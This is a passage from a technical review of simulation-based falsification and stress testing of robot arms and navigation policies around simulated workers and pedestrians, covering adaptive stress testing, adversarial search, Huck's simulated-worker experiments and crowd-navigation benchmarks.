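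Another type, the rapidly exploring random tree, grows towards randomly chosen states of the simulated world, so it spreads into situations that no run has reached. It needs a measure of the distance between two states, which is hard to define when a state mixes joint angles, hand positions and the contents of a tray. Most planners that use these trees also have to replay part of a run exactly.

A reinforcement-learning adversary is a learned policy. It observes the state of the simulation, chooses the simulated human's next movement, and receives a reward that depends on how close the robot comes to a violation. Training adjusts the adversary so that its movements earn more reward. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) notes that this approach suits long runs, because the search has to learn only a rule for choosing the next input. Unlike a fixed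 list of movements, the adversary can also react to what the robot does. However, training may take a very large number of simulations and can be unstable.

Researchers have used similar adversaries against learned robot policies. In *Keep on Going* (2025), an adversary disturbed a humanoid's sensor readings and motor commands within set bounds, at only a few moments in each run. In *RoboMD* (2024), Sagar, Duan and colleagues trained an adversary to find the colours, lighting and objects that make manipulation policies fail. When trained with the PPO algorithm, it correctly ranked a failed run above a successful one in 81 percent of pairs on average, but when trained with another algorithm, SAC, it did so in only 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

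The adversary in *RoboMD* moves through a space in which 512 numbers summarise the camera image and a short text. It predicts each outcome from the nearest run already labelled as a success or failure instead of simulating the arm at every step, so each step takes very little compute. On variations absent from its training, its predictions were 61 to 80 percent accurate, depending on the task. An engineer would have to simulate a predicted failure before calling it a counterexample. The failures are failed tasks, such as a dropped cube, rather than contacts with people.

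### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest robustness value favours the worst violation, however unlikely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a failure can almost always be reached if the surroundings are hostile enough, as when an oncoming car swerves into one's lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure. Among runs that end in a failure, the search maximises the product of p(x_t | s_t) over all time steps, where p is the probability density of disturbance x_t in state s_t.

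They turn this into a reward for a reinforcement-learning adversary:

- If the run ends in a failure, the adversary receives a fixed reward R_E, which is zero or more.
- If it ends without one, the adversary receives −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.
- At every earlier step, it receives log p(x_t | s_t).

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest total reward. The gap between R_E and −d must be large enough that the adversary never gets a higher reward by behaving normally and not causing a failure.

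Suppose a model of the worker draws the hand's acceleration at each step from a normal distribution. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of an acceleration z standard deviations from the average is z²/2. One jerk of three standard deviations adds 4.5, while ten steps of one standard deviation add 5 in total, so the search selects the jerk if both lead to a collision.

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from step to step. Under a simple model of this kind, a smooth push lasting ten steps is exactly as likely as a ten-step tremor of the same size, so the model cannot show whether a real worker is more likely to jerk than to push smoothly. Engineers can improve on this by letting the probabilities depend on what the hand is doing, such as whether it has started to reach for a part, but they then need data on how people reach.

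The fixed reward is also the same for a graze and a crushing blow. Once the search has found a failure, it only looks for more likely ones. For robots near people, engineers should therefore define failure by a force or speed limit rather than by contact alone.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one of which came as a program that hid its internal state. The search chose random seeds for the simulator and returned to an earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. They also developed a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and looks for the most likely scenario in which one fails and the other doesn't. Engineers could use it to find hazards that a robot policy avoided before retraining but no longer avoids.

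The original method used tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced it with deep reinforcement learning for a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. It found failures that were more likely to occur, and found them more efficiently.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an adversary rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those actions and never find a failure, especially if no miss distance is available to guide it. The exploration method they tried, go-explore, found failures at a pedestrian crossing without using the distance between car and pedestrian, including in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods found none.

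### What changes with a learned policy

Many learned policies choose their actions partly at random, so the same scenario can end safely in one run and in a violation in the next. Suppose an awkward reach leads to forbidden contact in 20 percent of runs. A search that simulates it once has an 80 percent chance of recording it as safe. Simulating it ten times lowers that chance to 11 percent, but a search limited to 200 runs can then cover only 20 scenarios.

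How the search combines repeated runs of a scenario also matters. If nine runs have a robustness value of 0.20 metres and the tenth has −0.05, the average is 0.175, which hides the violation. The minimum reveals it, but the minimum tends to fall as the number of repeats rises, so scenarios can be compared fairly only if they have the same number of runs. A sensible compromise is to run most scenarios once or twice and use more repeats only for those with low scores.

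Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning can both handle noisy scores, but tree planners that depend on exact replay need control of the policy's random seed. A search that chooses the seed along with the scenario may find a failure that depends on a rare random draw. The run is still a valid counterexample, but engineers should repeat the scenario with fresh seeds to learn whether the contact occurs in half of the runs or one in ten thousand.

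Camera input makes the space of possible inputs enormous. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and the policy receives new images at every step. Elimelech and colleagues proposed varying a description of the scene instead, which reduces the space to perhaps a few dozen parameters. The search then misses any fault that the description cannot express, such as one caused by a reflection on a tray whose shininess is fixed. The learned space in *RoboMD* is intermediate between these two spaces, but Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that some of its points do not correspond to any physically possible scene.

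The hardest problem for a surrogate is a cliff, where a tiny change in the scenario causes a large change in behaviour. In the worked example, the surrogate predicted 0.12 metres for a hand entering at 2.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, because a run at 2.0 seconds had given 0.12. If the policy switches to a different part of the tray when the hand enters after 2.1 seconds, the gripper may swing across the worker's path. The prediction would then be wrong despite its small standard deviation, and the search would be unlikely to test that scenario.

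The outcomes of learned policies do change like this. When Sagar and colleagues dimmed a red light in five stages while a policy tried to pick up a cube, the policy failed at the two brightest settings and succeeded at the other three. Even a robustness value doesn't show that a boundary between failure and success is near if the robot's whole path changes abruptly there.

It is therefore unwise to rely on a surrogate alone. Reserving part of the budget for random runs protects against false confidence, and evolutionary methods that use only the ranking of scenarios are less sensitive to how far the score drops at a cliff. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes newer methods that steer the search towards parts of the neural network that earlier tests left inactive. These methods need access to the network's internal activity, so an outside tester with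 only black-box access can't use them.

### Simulated people who attack the robot

An adversary that controls the human and is rewarded for collisions will soon learn to make the human walk into the robot. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which two simulated cars approached a crossing with two pedestrians. The search found 25 failures, and a pedestrian caused each one, typically by moving towards a car that had already stopped.

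The reward in that experiment already penalised unlikely movements, but walking towards a stopped car involves no unusual acceleration, so that penalty stayed small while the penalty for missing the car was very large. A likelihood term measures how probable each movement is, and a sequence of ordinary steps can still add up to something that hardly anyone would do. The definition of failure also contributed, because it included any approach within half a metre, even to a stationary car. A formula that applies only while the robot is moving would remove these cases, but it would still count a worker lunging at a moving arm as a failure.

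Corso, Du and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. The first rewarded the adversary for finding failures that differed from those it had found before. With this change, pedestrians caused 15 of the 25 failures, a car braking too little for a pedestrian caused 4, and one car following another too closely caused 6. The second change, tested with one car and one pedestrian, counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of rules for safe driving. The search then found cases such as a car that failed to stop because of sensor noise.

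A rule about fault is less suitable for a robot arm. One of the flawed cells that Huck and colleagues searched with virtual humans in 2021 had a sensor mat that stopped the robot when a worker stepped on it. The mat was too narrow, so the worker could walk around it and reach in behind the fence. A search that counted only errors by the robot would have discarded this hazard.

Behavioural constraints forbid some actions. Engineers can cap hand speed, limit the joints to human ranges and require the worker to pick up a part before placing it. These constraints are easy to explain to an assessor and shrink the search space, but they can exclude real accidents. For example, a worker who trips and throws out an arm may exceed any speed cap based on normal work, so the search would never test that case.

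A penalty for departing from normal behaviour needs only a description of the normal procedure, whereas a likelihood term needs probabilities that few workplaces have measured. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, combined workflow constraints with a ranking that put small deviations from the expected procedure first. The search would try a worker who skips a step before one who abandons the task. But distance from the procedure is a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs. Reaching in early to straighten a part may depart considerably from the written instructions and still happen every day.

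For the arm at the table, the most defensible approach is to use hard constraints only to rule out what a human body cannot do, and likelihoods or deviation penalties only to decide what to test first. The trip would then remain in the search space, but late in the test order. Someone still has to replay each counterexample and judge whether it could happen, as Huck and colleagues require in their method. If the search finds nothing, the engineers should report the constraints and penalties with the result, because the search did not test worker behavior outside those limits.

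## Experiments with simulated workers in robot cells

Between 2020 and 2024, Huck and his colleagues in Karlsruhe ran experiments in which a search program steered a simulated worker around a robot. None of the robots used a learned policy. In most experiments, the researchers built a flaw into the fences, sensors or layout and checked whether the search found it.

### Steering the worker step by step

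In 2020, Huck and colleagues simulated a robot cell with safety fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. They used tree search to choose among the virtual worker's 30 combined movements. Each movement lasted 0.2 seconds, so in a run of eight movements a worker walking at 1.6 m/s could cover at most about 2.6 metres, and the result depended on where the worker started. The researchers used one starting point to test the narrowed scanner field and another to test the protruding elbow joint and the missing fence, arguing that a real user would also choose sensible starting points. But they knew where these flaws were, and a user who doesn't may have to repeat the search from many places.

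After each action, the search received a reward of e^v / (d² + 1), where v is the speed of the robot's fastest joint and d is its distance from the worker. The reward grows as the robot speeds up or the worker gets closer. Huck and colleagues left out the likelihood term of adaptive stress testing because they wanted to find hazards regardless of their probability.

They compared random search with two versions of tree search, one of which commits to the most promising action after a certain number of runs and continues from there. Both versions found the narrowed scanner field and the missing piece of fence in all ten attempts, while random search found the narrowed field in three and the missing piece of fence in eight. Across the three flaws, random search needed 81 to 167 runs on average and the tree searches needed 35 to 80, counting each failed attempt as 200 runs. Neither version of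 tree search was clearly better.

Huck and colleagues then applied the method to six workplaces. The worker could now also stand still, which raised the number of combined movements to 36. A run counted as a violation only if the contact force exceeded the limit for the body region. Huck gives the results in his thesis, with ten attempts per method and cell and at most 320 runs per attempt:

| Flaw in the cell | Attempts that missed it, random / tree search | Average runs needed, random / tree search |
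|---|---|---|
| Sensor mat leaves the sides of the cell open | 4 / 1 | 203.4 / 131.6 |
| Scanner fields of two neighbouring robots do not overlap | 2 / 0 | 174.3 / 69.4 |
| Table height lets the slowed robot hit the worker's head | 1 / 0 | 115.8 / 83.1 |
| Workpiece adds mass to the arm and raises the contact force | 0 / 0 | 71.1 / 24.6 |
| Feed opening is too close to the robot | 0 / 0 | 37.4 / 12.8 |
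| Robot slows too late after the worker crosses the light curtain | 0 / 0 | 28.5 / 14.9 |

In total, random search missed the flaw in 7 of 60 attempts, and tree search missed it in 1. Huck replayed the tree search failure. The worker had learned to walk around the right side of the sensor mat and touch the robot near its base, where the arm moves slowly and the force stays below the limit. The search kept returning to this harmless contact and never found the dangerous one on the left.

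The flaw involving the workpiece created a hazard that is hard to see on a drawing. The robot reached out of its cell at a reduced speed, which kept contact forces below the limit while the gripper was empty. After the robot picked up a part, the extra mass pushed the force over the limit. A worker was in danger only from when the robot gripped the part until its arm returned behind the light curtain.

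### Workers who change the routine

A simulated worker can collide with a robot just by walking and leaning, but a job involves other actions too. In their second study of 2021, Huck and colleagues simulated a worker who supplies parts to a robot arm while an automated vehicle carries the finished parts away. In the normal routine, the worker walks to a storage station, picks up a part, waits for the vehicle to pass, walks back, puts the part in front of the robot and waits again.

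In these experiments, a simulated worker's behaviour consists of a sequence of six actions and three motion parameters. Each action is one of four (walk, pick up, wait, put down), and the parameters are the walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the worker puts the part. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, and trying only five values for each parameter would raise the number of behaviours to 512,000.

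Many of these sequences are impossible, such as those in which the worker puts down a part before picking one up. Huck and colleagues removed them using a finite state machine, a model that tracks where the worker and the part are and lists the actions possible in each situation. Only 266 of the 4,096 sequences passed this check, which requires no simulation.

They ordered the remaining sequences by their *error distance* from the normal routine, which is the smallest number of basic errors that turns one into the other. A basic error adds an action, leaves one out, replaces one with another or swaps two neighbouring actions. Spelling checkers use almost the same measure to compare words. Putting the part down after the final wait instead of before it is a swap, so the distance is 1. A worker who walks to the storage station, waits twice, picks up a part and waits twice more has replaced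 three actions, so the distance is 3.

### The risk score

The search also needed a number for how dangerous each run was. For every simulation step, Huck and colleagues computed a risk score r:

- r = 0 if the robot moves more slowly than a threshold, typically 0.25 m/s.
- r = e^(−d) if the robot is at or above the threshold and is not touching the worker, where d is the distance between them.
- r = 1 + F/F_max if the robot is at or above the threshold and is touching the worker, where F is the estimated contact force and F_max is the limit for that body region.

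A run's score is the highest value at any step. A fast arm scores 0.14 at two metres from the worker, 0.61 at half a metre and 0.90 at ten centimetres. A contact at half the force limit scores 1.5. Huck and colleagues counted a run as hazardous if it scored above 1.7, which means a contact force above 70 percent of the limit.

A force formula such as "the force never exceeds 70 percent of the limit" has the same robustness value for every run without contact, however close the arm came, so that value can't guide a search towards the first contact. The middle case of the risk score solves this problem. The score rises towards 1 as the arm approaches and continues upwards from 1 when contact begins.

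The first case is a weakness because the score is zero, whatever the force, when the gripper presses a hand against the table at 0.2 m/s. This search therefore cannot find slow crushing, one of the main dangers for a worker who reaches between parts. Engineers who use the score for a force-limited arm should apply the speed threshold only when there is no contact.

### Guided search against random search

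The guided search first simulated the sequences in order of error distance, each with the normal motion parameters. It then took the sequences that were not yet hazardous, starting with the highest risk score, and used Nelder–Mead to look for a walking speed and a part position that raised the score further. Each sequence got at most eight refinement runs. With three parameters, Nelder–Mead needs four runs to set up its starting points, which left at most four to improve on them.

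Huck and colleagues compared this search with a variant that chose sequences for refinement at random, with probabilities proportional to their risk scores, and with a purely random search over the same 266 sequences. They made ten attempts with each method. The table gives the average number of hazardous behaviours found, with the lowest and highest attempt in brackets:

| Runs per attempt | Random search | Strict order of risk | Probability proportional to risk |
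|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26.7 (24–29) | 34.0 (30–38) | 23.7 (21–27) |
| 300 | 17.2 (9–24) | 16.9 (14–19) | 11.9 (10–16) |

With 500 runs, the worst attempt using the strict-order search found more hazards than the best attempt using random search. With 300 runs, the two methods' averages were almost equal, but the strict-order search varied less between attempts. The probabilistic variant did worst at both run limits because it used runs on low-risk sequences that were unlikely to become hazardous.

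The way the search divided its runs helps explain the difference. It reserved up to 60 percent of them for the first phase. With 500 runs, this was enough to simulate all 266 sequences once, leaving 234 runs for refinement. With 300 runs, it simulated only the 180 sequences closest to the normal routine. A random search that draws each sequence independently would reach about 226 different sequences in 500 runs and 180 in 300. Part of the lead with 500 runs may therefore come simply from trying every sequence.

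Error distance had a visible effect only with the smaller budget. With 300 runs, the hazardous behaviours that the strict search found were on average 2.6 errors away from the normal routine, compared with 3.0 for random search. This difference is largely due to the ordering, since the strict search skipped the most distant sequences. With 500 runs it skipped none, and the averages were 3.2 for the strict search and 3.1 for random search.

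The experiment shows that a risk score can help when there are enough runs to look at everything first, but not that guided search finds more faults. Huck and colleagues had built in flaws that let the arm and the vehicle injure a worker who departed from the routine, and a single flaw can produce many hazardous sequences. An engineer repairing the cell would need to know whether the search found both dangers, and can't tell this from the counts of 34 and 26.7.

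The scenario was also small and fairly easy. One attempt found 38 hazardous sequences, so at least 14 percent of the 266 were hazardous. Well-protected cells should have far fewer, so these results are little evidence of how the methods would perform there. Huck and colleagues also did not compare the methods with an exhaustive search, which they considered too time-consuming, so nobody knows how many hazardous sequences every method missed.

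Huck later examined how the difficulty of a cell affects the comparison between guided and random search. The guided search used tree search to choose the actions and picked the motion parameters at random, with 500 runs per attempt. It found more hazardous sequences than random search at a drilling station with a laser scanner and at a gearbox assembly station with a light curtain. Random search found more at the gearbox station without the light curtain. Huck then varied how quickly the robot stopped after the worker reached through the curtain. Random search did better when the stop was slow or absent, and the guided search did better by a growing margin as the stop became faster.

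This suggests starting with random search on an early design, where violations are common and a broad sample is useful, and switching to guided search once the obvious faults are gone. In further experiments in the thesis, Huck found that the refinement step, which optimises the motion parameters with Nelder–Mead, had no significant advantage over combining tree search with random parameters.

### Adversaries that miss the point

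A simulated worker can also earn a high reward without exposing a hazard. Huck describes a case study with a mobile robot on a factory floor. Ceiling cameras tracked the workers, a controller predicted their movements and planned the robot's path around them, and laser scanners at the front and back of the robot triggered an emergency stop. A reinforcement-learning adversary controlled one worker's speed and direction.

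In one version, the adversary was rewarded for risk at every step. It learned to cause one near-collision after another, because a collision would have ended the run and stopped the rewards. This behaviour almost disappeared when the adversary was rewarded only for the highest risk value in the run. The robustness value of an "always" formula has the same advantage. The adversaries found many more critical collisions than random search, but their collisions were only slightly more varied. They also found a gap between the front and rear scanner zones, which the worker stepped into after waiting for the robot to pass.

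A search may also find real collisions that are of no use to the engineer. *Relevant Safety Falsification by Automata Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Cronrath, Huck and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in learning adversaries, which can settle on high-risk behaviour with little relevance. The method constrains the adversary with automata and rewards it for relevant behaviour. It sets the size of that reward by Lagrangian relaxation, which turns a requirement into a weighted term of the objective and adjusts the weight. A fixed weight would be hard to choose, because the adversary ignores relevance if the weight is too low and stops looking for danger if it is too high.

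Cronrath and colleagues compared their method with random sampling and approximate Q-learning, which learns to estimate the long-term reward for each action, in a simulated task shared by a worker and a robot. Their method produced behaviours that were as hazardous as those from the other two methods but more relevant. The benefit to an engineer depends on how the automaton defines relevance.

The European research project VALU3S worked instead on how to judge each test run. Its *Simulation-Based Testing for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes test oracles, programs that compare the data stream from a simulation with a model of the task and output a diagnosis. One type checks a list of constraints, which can take a long time to write. Another follows the steps of the task but can't give the root cause of a failure.

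The VALU3S project's tool, HuroCTest, coordinates the simulation with a constraint-based oracle and gives the verdict while the test runs. The project's *Coordination of Test Generation, Execution and Validation* evaluates the tool qualitatively with ten participants, mostly researchers and engineers. The evaluation supports a claim that the tool reduces manual work, but gives no evidence about how many hazards it would find. VALU3S also acknowledges that the simulated scenarios need to cover more of the real workplace.

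### Robots that do not always react in the same way

The searches by Huck and his colleagues assume that the robot system is deterministic. If the starting state is also fixed, only the worker's behaviour can change the outcome, so one simulation is enough to classify each behaviour.

Huck and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that industrial robots usually follow a fixed program and are robust to outside influences. Where an effect varies, such as the payload or the stopping distance, they recommend assuming the worst case. This is reasonable for the stopping distance, because an engineer can look up or measure the longest one. A learned policy has no equivalent figure, because the worst motion it might choose when a hand enters the tray is what the search is supposed to find.

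Engineers could test a cell by assuming the arm may make any motion its speed and joint limits allow. This would be a strict test of the scanner and the protective stop, and a cell that passed would not depend on the policy to keep the worker safe. But engineers would learn nothing about the policy itself, and few cells in which a worker reaches between the parts would pass.

Some learned policies satisfy the assumption of determinism. A network that outputs one fixed action for each set of camera images is deterministic if the simulator produces the same images each time. If a policy chooses its actions partly at random, fixing the random seed makes it deterministic, but the search then tests only one of the many ways the policy might react to each worker.

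The parts of the method that describe only the worker are the easiest to keep. Error distance, for example, compares two lists of human actions and doesn't depend on the robot. The state machine needs more care because the robot's behavior affects which actions the worker can take. In the 2021 experiment, the robot always left the part where the program put it, so the engineers could work out the possible actions in advance. If a learned policy drops a part on the floor, the worker may be unable to continue the planned sequence, or may bend down under the arm to retrieve it. The state machine then has to follow the simulation, and the list of 266 possible sequences can no longer be complete before the first run.

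The risk score also carries over, because it uses only speed, distance and force. If a sequence produces a hazardous contact, engineers can still record it as hazardous and move on, as the 2021 search does. But a low score from a single run no longer justifies putting a sequence at the end of the queue, since the next run might go differently. Running each of the 266 sequences ten times would take 2,660 simulations, more than five times the largest budget in that study.

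Random reactions affect Nelder–Mead most because it moves by comparing individual scores. One lucky run can send it in the wrong direction, and eight runs are too few to repeat any. Choosing motion parameters at random avoids this problem and worked about as well in Huck's tests. Tree search is less affected because it averages the rewards for each action. But it identifies a situation only by the actions that led to it. With a random policy, the same actions can leave the arm in different places, so the search needs more runs before its averages are reliable.

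The two-level method, which searches a coarse model before running detailed simulations, is harder to transfer to learned controllers. It worked well at the drilling station, where the coarse model reduced 17,441 possible sequences to 22 and the simulation confirmed 21 of them. But the method requires someone to write down in advance how the robot reacts to each event. Huck notes that this is difficult when the system contains a neural network, and that searching directly in the simulation may then be more suitable.

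Testing a learned policy also requires a more detailed simulated worker. The scanners and light curtains in these cells responded only to the worker's position, so the virtual worker's appearance made no difference. A policy that uses cameras may react to a sleeve, a shadow or the direction of a reach. The worker in the step-by-step experiments had no moving arms, so a search with that worker could not test how the policy responds when someone reaches into the tray.

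## Experiments with learned arm and navigation policies around simulated people

In most experiments that put a learned policy near simulated people, researchers choose a kind of simulated person, draw the starting conditions at random and count the runs that end in a collision. They do not search for violations. The count applies only to the kind of person simulated. In one set of tests described below, the same policy's collisions rose from 10 to 506 when only the pedestrians' behaviour changed.

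### Replayed recordings

Playing back motion capture makes a simulated person move realistically without a model of human movement. Thumm and Althoff (2022) did this in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy that moved a simulated six-joint arm to a target pose while a simulated person worked at the table the arm stood on. The policy received the arm's joint positions and speeds, the target, and the positions of the person's head and wrists relative to the gripper, but it had no camera. The person's movements came from a single recording in a public motion-capture library, in which somebody walks up to a table and uses a wrench.

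The researchers trained the policy with and without a safety layer. Five times a second, the policy chose a new intermediate pose. The layer checked the motion 250 times a second, in three steps:

1. It computed all the space the person could occupy before the arm came to a complete stop, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
2. It computed the space the arm would sweep if it continued for one more time step and then braked.
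3. If the two spaces did not overlap, the arm carried on. If they did, the arm followed the braking motion that had passed the previous check.

The arm starts at rest and every approved motion ends in a stop, so a safe stop is always available as long as the assumptions hold.

Each training run had 6,000 episodes. In the first experiment, the target poses were random, and without the layer the moving arm hit the person in about 20 percent of episodes, or about 1,200. Thumm and Althoff report only rates, so the counts here are calculated from them. In the second experiment, they placed the start and target so that the shortest path ran into the person. Without the layer, the arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes during the second half, or roughly 750 of 3,000. With the layer, the moving arm never hit the person in either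 experiment. Only the policy with the layer learned to go around the person to reach the target.

Every episode used the same recording of a person, changing only its starting moment, chosen at random within one second, and its position, shifted by up to 0.2 metres in each horizontal direction. If each of these three ranges is divided into ten parts, there are 1,000 combinations, and 6,000 episodes visit each one about six times. Further episodes would have added little variety, much less than a second recording. The recording shows one person doing one job at one speed, although Thumm and Althoff call the motion diverse and complex. They did plan to train on a more complex set of movements.

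The layer's guarantee comes from its calculation, so the absence of collisions in simulation is mainly evidence that the program carries out that calculation correctly. Replaying one wrench movement gives little evidence that a worker's hand stays below 2 m/s, as the layer assumes. With the acceleration limits in the experiment, a joint at its top speed of 2 radians per second takes slightly more than 0.2 seconds to brake. In that time, a hand moving at 3 m/s would travel 0.2 metres further than the layer allows for. Violations can only come from a broken assumption or a programming error, so a falsification search on the policy and layer together should vary the hand speed, sensor error and delay.

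Recorded human motion also does not react to the robot. At the end of training with random targets, about 10 percent of the episodes with the layer ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff count these as safe collisions. A real worker who saw the arm would usually have stopped, so most of these runs would be spurious counterexamples to a formula that forbids all contact.

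*Human-Robot Gym* (2023) offers more variety, with eight simulated tasks that include object inspection, handovers and collaborative manipulation. Each task has its own set of recorded human movements. The suite also includes SaRA, the software on which Thumm and Althoff based part of their safety layer. It is meant for training and comparing policies, but engineers could build a falsification test from it by searching over the recordings, their starting moments and their playback speeds. Changing the playback speed imitates haste only crudely, because people who hurry also take different paths. Handovers are particularly hard to replay realistically because a real person waits for a late robot and adjusts their hand as the gripper arrives.

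### Scripted motion

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) built their simulated tests on *Human-Robot Gym* but used an even simpler stand-in for a person, a sphere that moved across the table in fixed patterns. They tested diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and produce a short sequence of actions by starting with a random sequence and gradually removing noise. The simulated policies received the positions of the gripper and objects, so a person's clothing or shadow could not have affected them.

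Their safety filter works much like the layer described above, slowing or stopping the arm along the path the policy intended. They compared it with a control barrier function, a common type of filter that pushes the arm away from an obstacle. Across three tasks with 100 runs each, the arm completed 69 percent of runs with the braking filter in the mode that requires a full stop before any contact, 70 percent with the same controller and the filter switched off, and 4 percent with the control barrier function.

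Römer and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy's training data. The demonstrations contain no sudden detours, so a filter that pushes the arm aside puts the policy in positions it has never encountered, and it often fails to recover. This is another reason to test the policy and its safety functions together, since a safety function changes what the policy observes next.

In experiments on a real arm, the tasks were sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. The measured runs of the fork task used a printed face. The unfiltered policies violated the safety constraint in 56 percent of time steps on average and at least once in every run, while the filtered policies had no violations. A violation does not necessarily mean contact, because the constraint compares the space the arm could reach with the space the person could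 reach. The reported results do not include collision counts.

The AI-CPS benchmark, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, also concerns manipulation but has little bearing on robots near people. Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, a survey of research with that simulator, list inserting a peg in a hole, stacking, opening a door and placing cloth among the benchmark's tasks. Violations in these tasks concern the objects, so engineers would have to add a person and a formula about contact with that person to test robots near people.

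### Pedestrians who follow rules

Navigation researchers usually simulate pedestrians with rules. A popular one is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), in which each pedestrian heads for a goal and chooses a velocity that avoids the others, assuming they will do their share to avoid a collision. Researchers can make the pedestrians *reactive*, so that they also avoid the robot, or *non-reactive*, so that they avoid only one another.

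Pedestrians who don't react to the robot make a simulated test harder, but a robot can pass it by avoiding the crowd. Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, examined a widely used simulator in which a robot crosses a 12-by-12-metre area among 20 such pedestrians. The robot could leave the area and go around the crowd. CrowdNav++, a learned policy that predicts where pedestrians will go, did this in 16.1 percent of its successful runs, and the policy that Li and Garcke propose did so in 19.8 percent.

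They then added walls, counted touching a wall as a collision, and retrained the learned policies. The success rate of CrowdNav++ fell from the 87.0 percent reported earlier to about 74.5 percent, and that of the new policy fell from 90.6 to 84.7 percent. Both would have dropped to about 73 percent if the old runs had only been rescored, so the new policy adapted to the walls and CrowdNav++ hardly did. A falsification test can go wrong in the same way if its formula includes only the distance to pedestrians, because a robot that drives off the map then gets an excellent robustness value.

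### What politeness hides

*Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven navigation methods in reactive, non-reactive and mixed crowds. The crowds again had 20 pedestrians, all following ORCA, in a 12-by-12-metre area. Each method had 1,250 runs per type of crowd. The table converts the published collision rates into numbers of runs.

| Method | Reactive | Half of each | Non-reactive |
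|---|---|---|---|
| GenSafeNav, learned with non-reactive crowds | 0 | 17 | 35 |
| RCRA, learned, adjusts to each crowd | 9 | 49 | 56 |
| GenSafeNav, learned with varied crowds | 2 | 40 | 98 |
| CrowdNav++, learned | 68 | 182 | 260 |
| ORCA, rule-based | 9 | 148 | 365 |
| GenSafeNav, learned with reactive crowds | 10 | 220 | 506 |
| BRNE, a planner that expects cooperation | 30 | 674 | 950 |

In the non-reactive crowd, the learned policies had collision rates from 2.8 to 40.5 percent. BRNE, which is not a learned policy, had the highest rate, at 76 percent.

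The three versions of GenSafeNav give the most informative comparison because they share a network design but were trained in different crowds. Someone who tested them only in the reactive crowd would see 0, 2 and 10 collisions and might reasonably prefer the version with 10, because its average path was 10.7 metres, compared with 16.2 metres for the most cautious version. In the non-reactive crowd, the shorter path comes with about 500 collisions. The reactive test also ranks two policies in the wrong order. GenSafeNav trained in reactive crowds has 10 collisions in that test, compared with 68 for CrowdNav++, but it has almost twice as many as CrowdNav++ when pedestrians ignore the robot.

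A simulated pedestrian who steps aside can make up for the robot's mistakes. If a robot with a radius of 0.3 metres meets a pedestrian with a radius of 0.4 metres head-on, they have to move a total of 0.7 metres apart sideways to avoid touching, no matter which of them moves. If each is supposed to cover half of that distance, a robot that steps aside by 0.4 metres passes a pedestrian who steps aside by 0.35 metres with 0.05 metres to spare. If the pedestrian walks straight on, the same robot is 0.3 metres short. If the pedestrian always steps aside by 0.7 metres, even a robot that does nothing to avoid them passes the test.

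A guided search that varies only starting positions and goals will still miss violations that the simulated pedestrian prevents by stepping aside. The pedestrian restores the clearance the robot fails to keep in each scenario, so the robustness values stay positive and don't reveal the violation. Training with such pedestrians makes this worse, because a policy rewarded for reaching its goal quickly will learn that pedestrians make room when it pushes towards them. It will then rely on this even with people who don't notice it because they are looking at their phones.

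RCRA estimates from each pedestrian's recent movement whether that person is reacting, and is more cautious near those who do not seem to be. The estimate helps a good deal, but RCRA still has 56 collisions in the non-reactive crowd, compared with 35 for the version that always assumes the worst case.

However, non-reactive pedestrians will walk into a robot that has already stopped, as the recorded worker did, so real people may have prevented some of the collisions in the right-hand column. They are also not the worst case, because some people approach a robot out of curiosity and others dodge to the same side as the robot. For falsification, it is sensible to make the pedestrian's reaction a scenario parameter, with "none" as one of its values, and to replay each counterexample with a person who does react. A violation that remains is serious, but even one that disappears needs a judgement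 about how likely a person is to fail to notice the robot.

Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, found that researchers usually test a navigation policy on the same pedestrian model they used in training, with new starting positions. They instead tested policies on a mixture of pedestrians that followed ORCA, followed a learned avoidance policy or walked in straight lines, all with randomised settings. SARL, an earlier learned policy, had 153 collisions with unfamiliar pedestrians, while a modified version had 28.

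The modified version was trained with pedestrians whose ORCA movements contained increasing amounts of random noise. It estimated how far each pedestrian strayed from ORCA and kept a greater distance from the erratic ones. The share of runs with any collision fell from 26 to 11 percent. The number of collisions fell more steeply because SARL often hit several people in one run. Pohland and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not move with this kind of random noise. The noise was still useful in training, which suggests that variety can make a policy more careful even when it is unrealistic. A test needs more realism than that for its collision rate to serve as a prediction.

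### Behaviour generated by a language model

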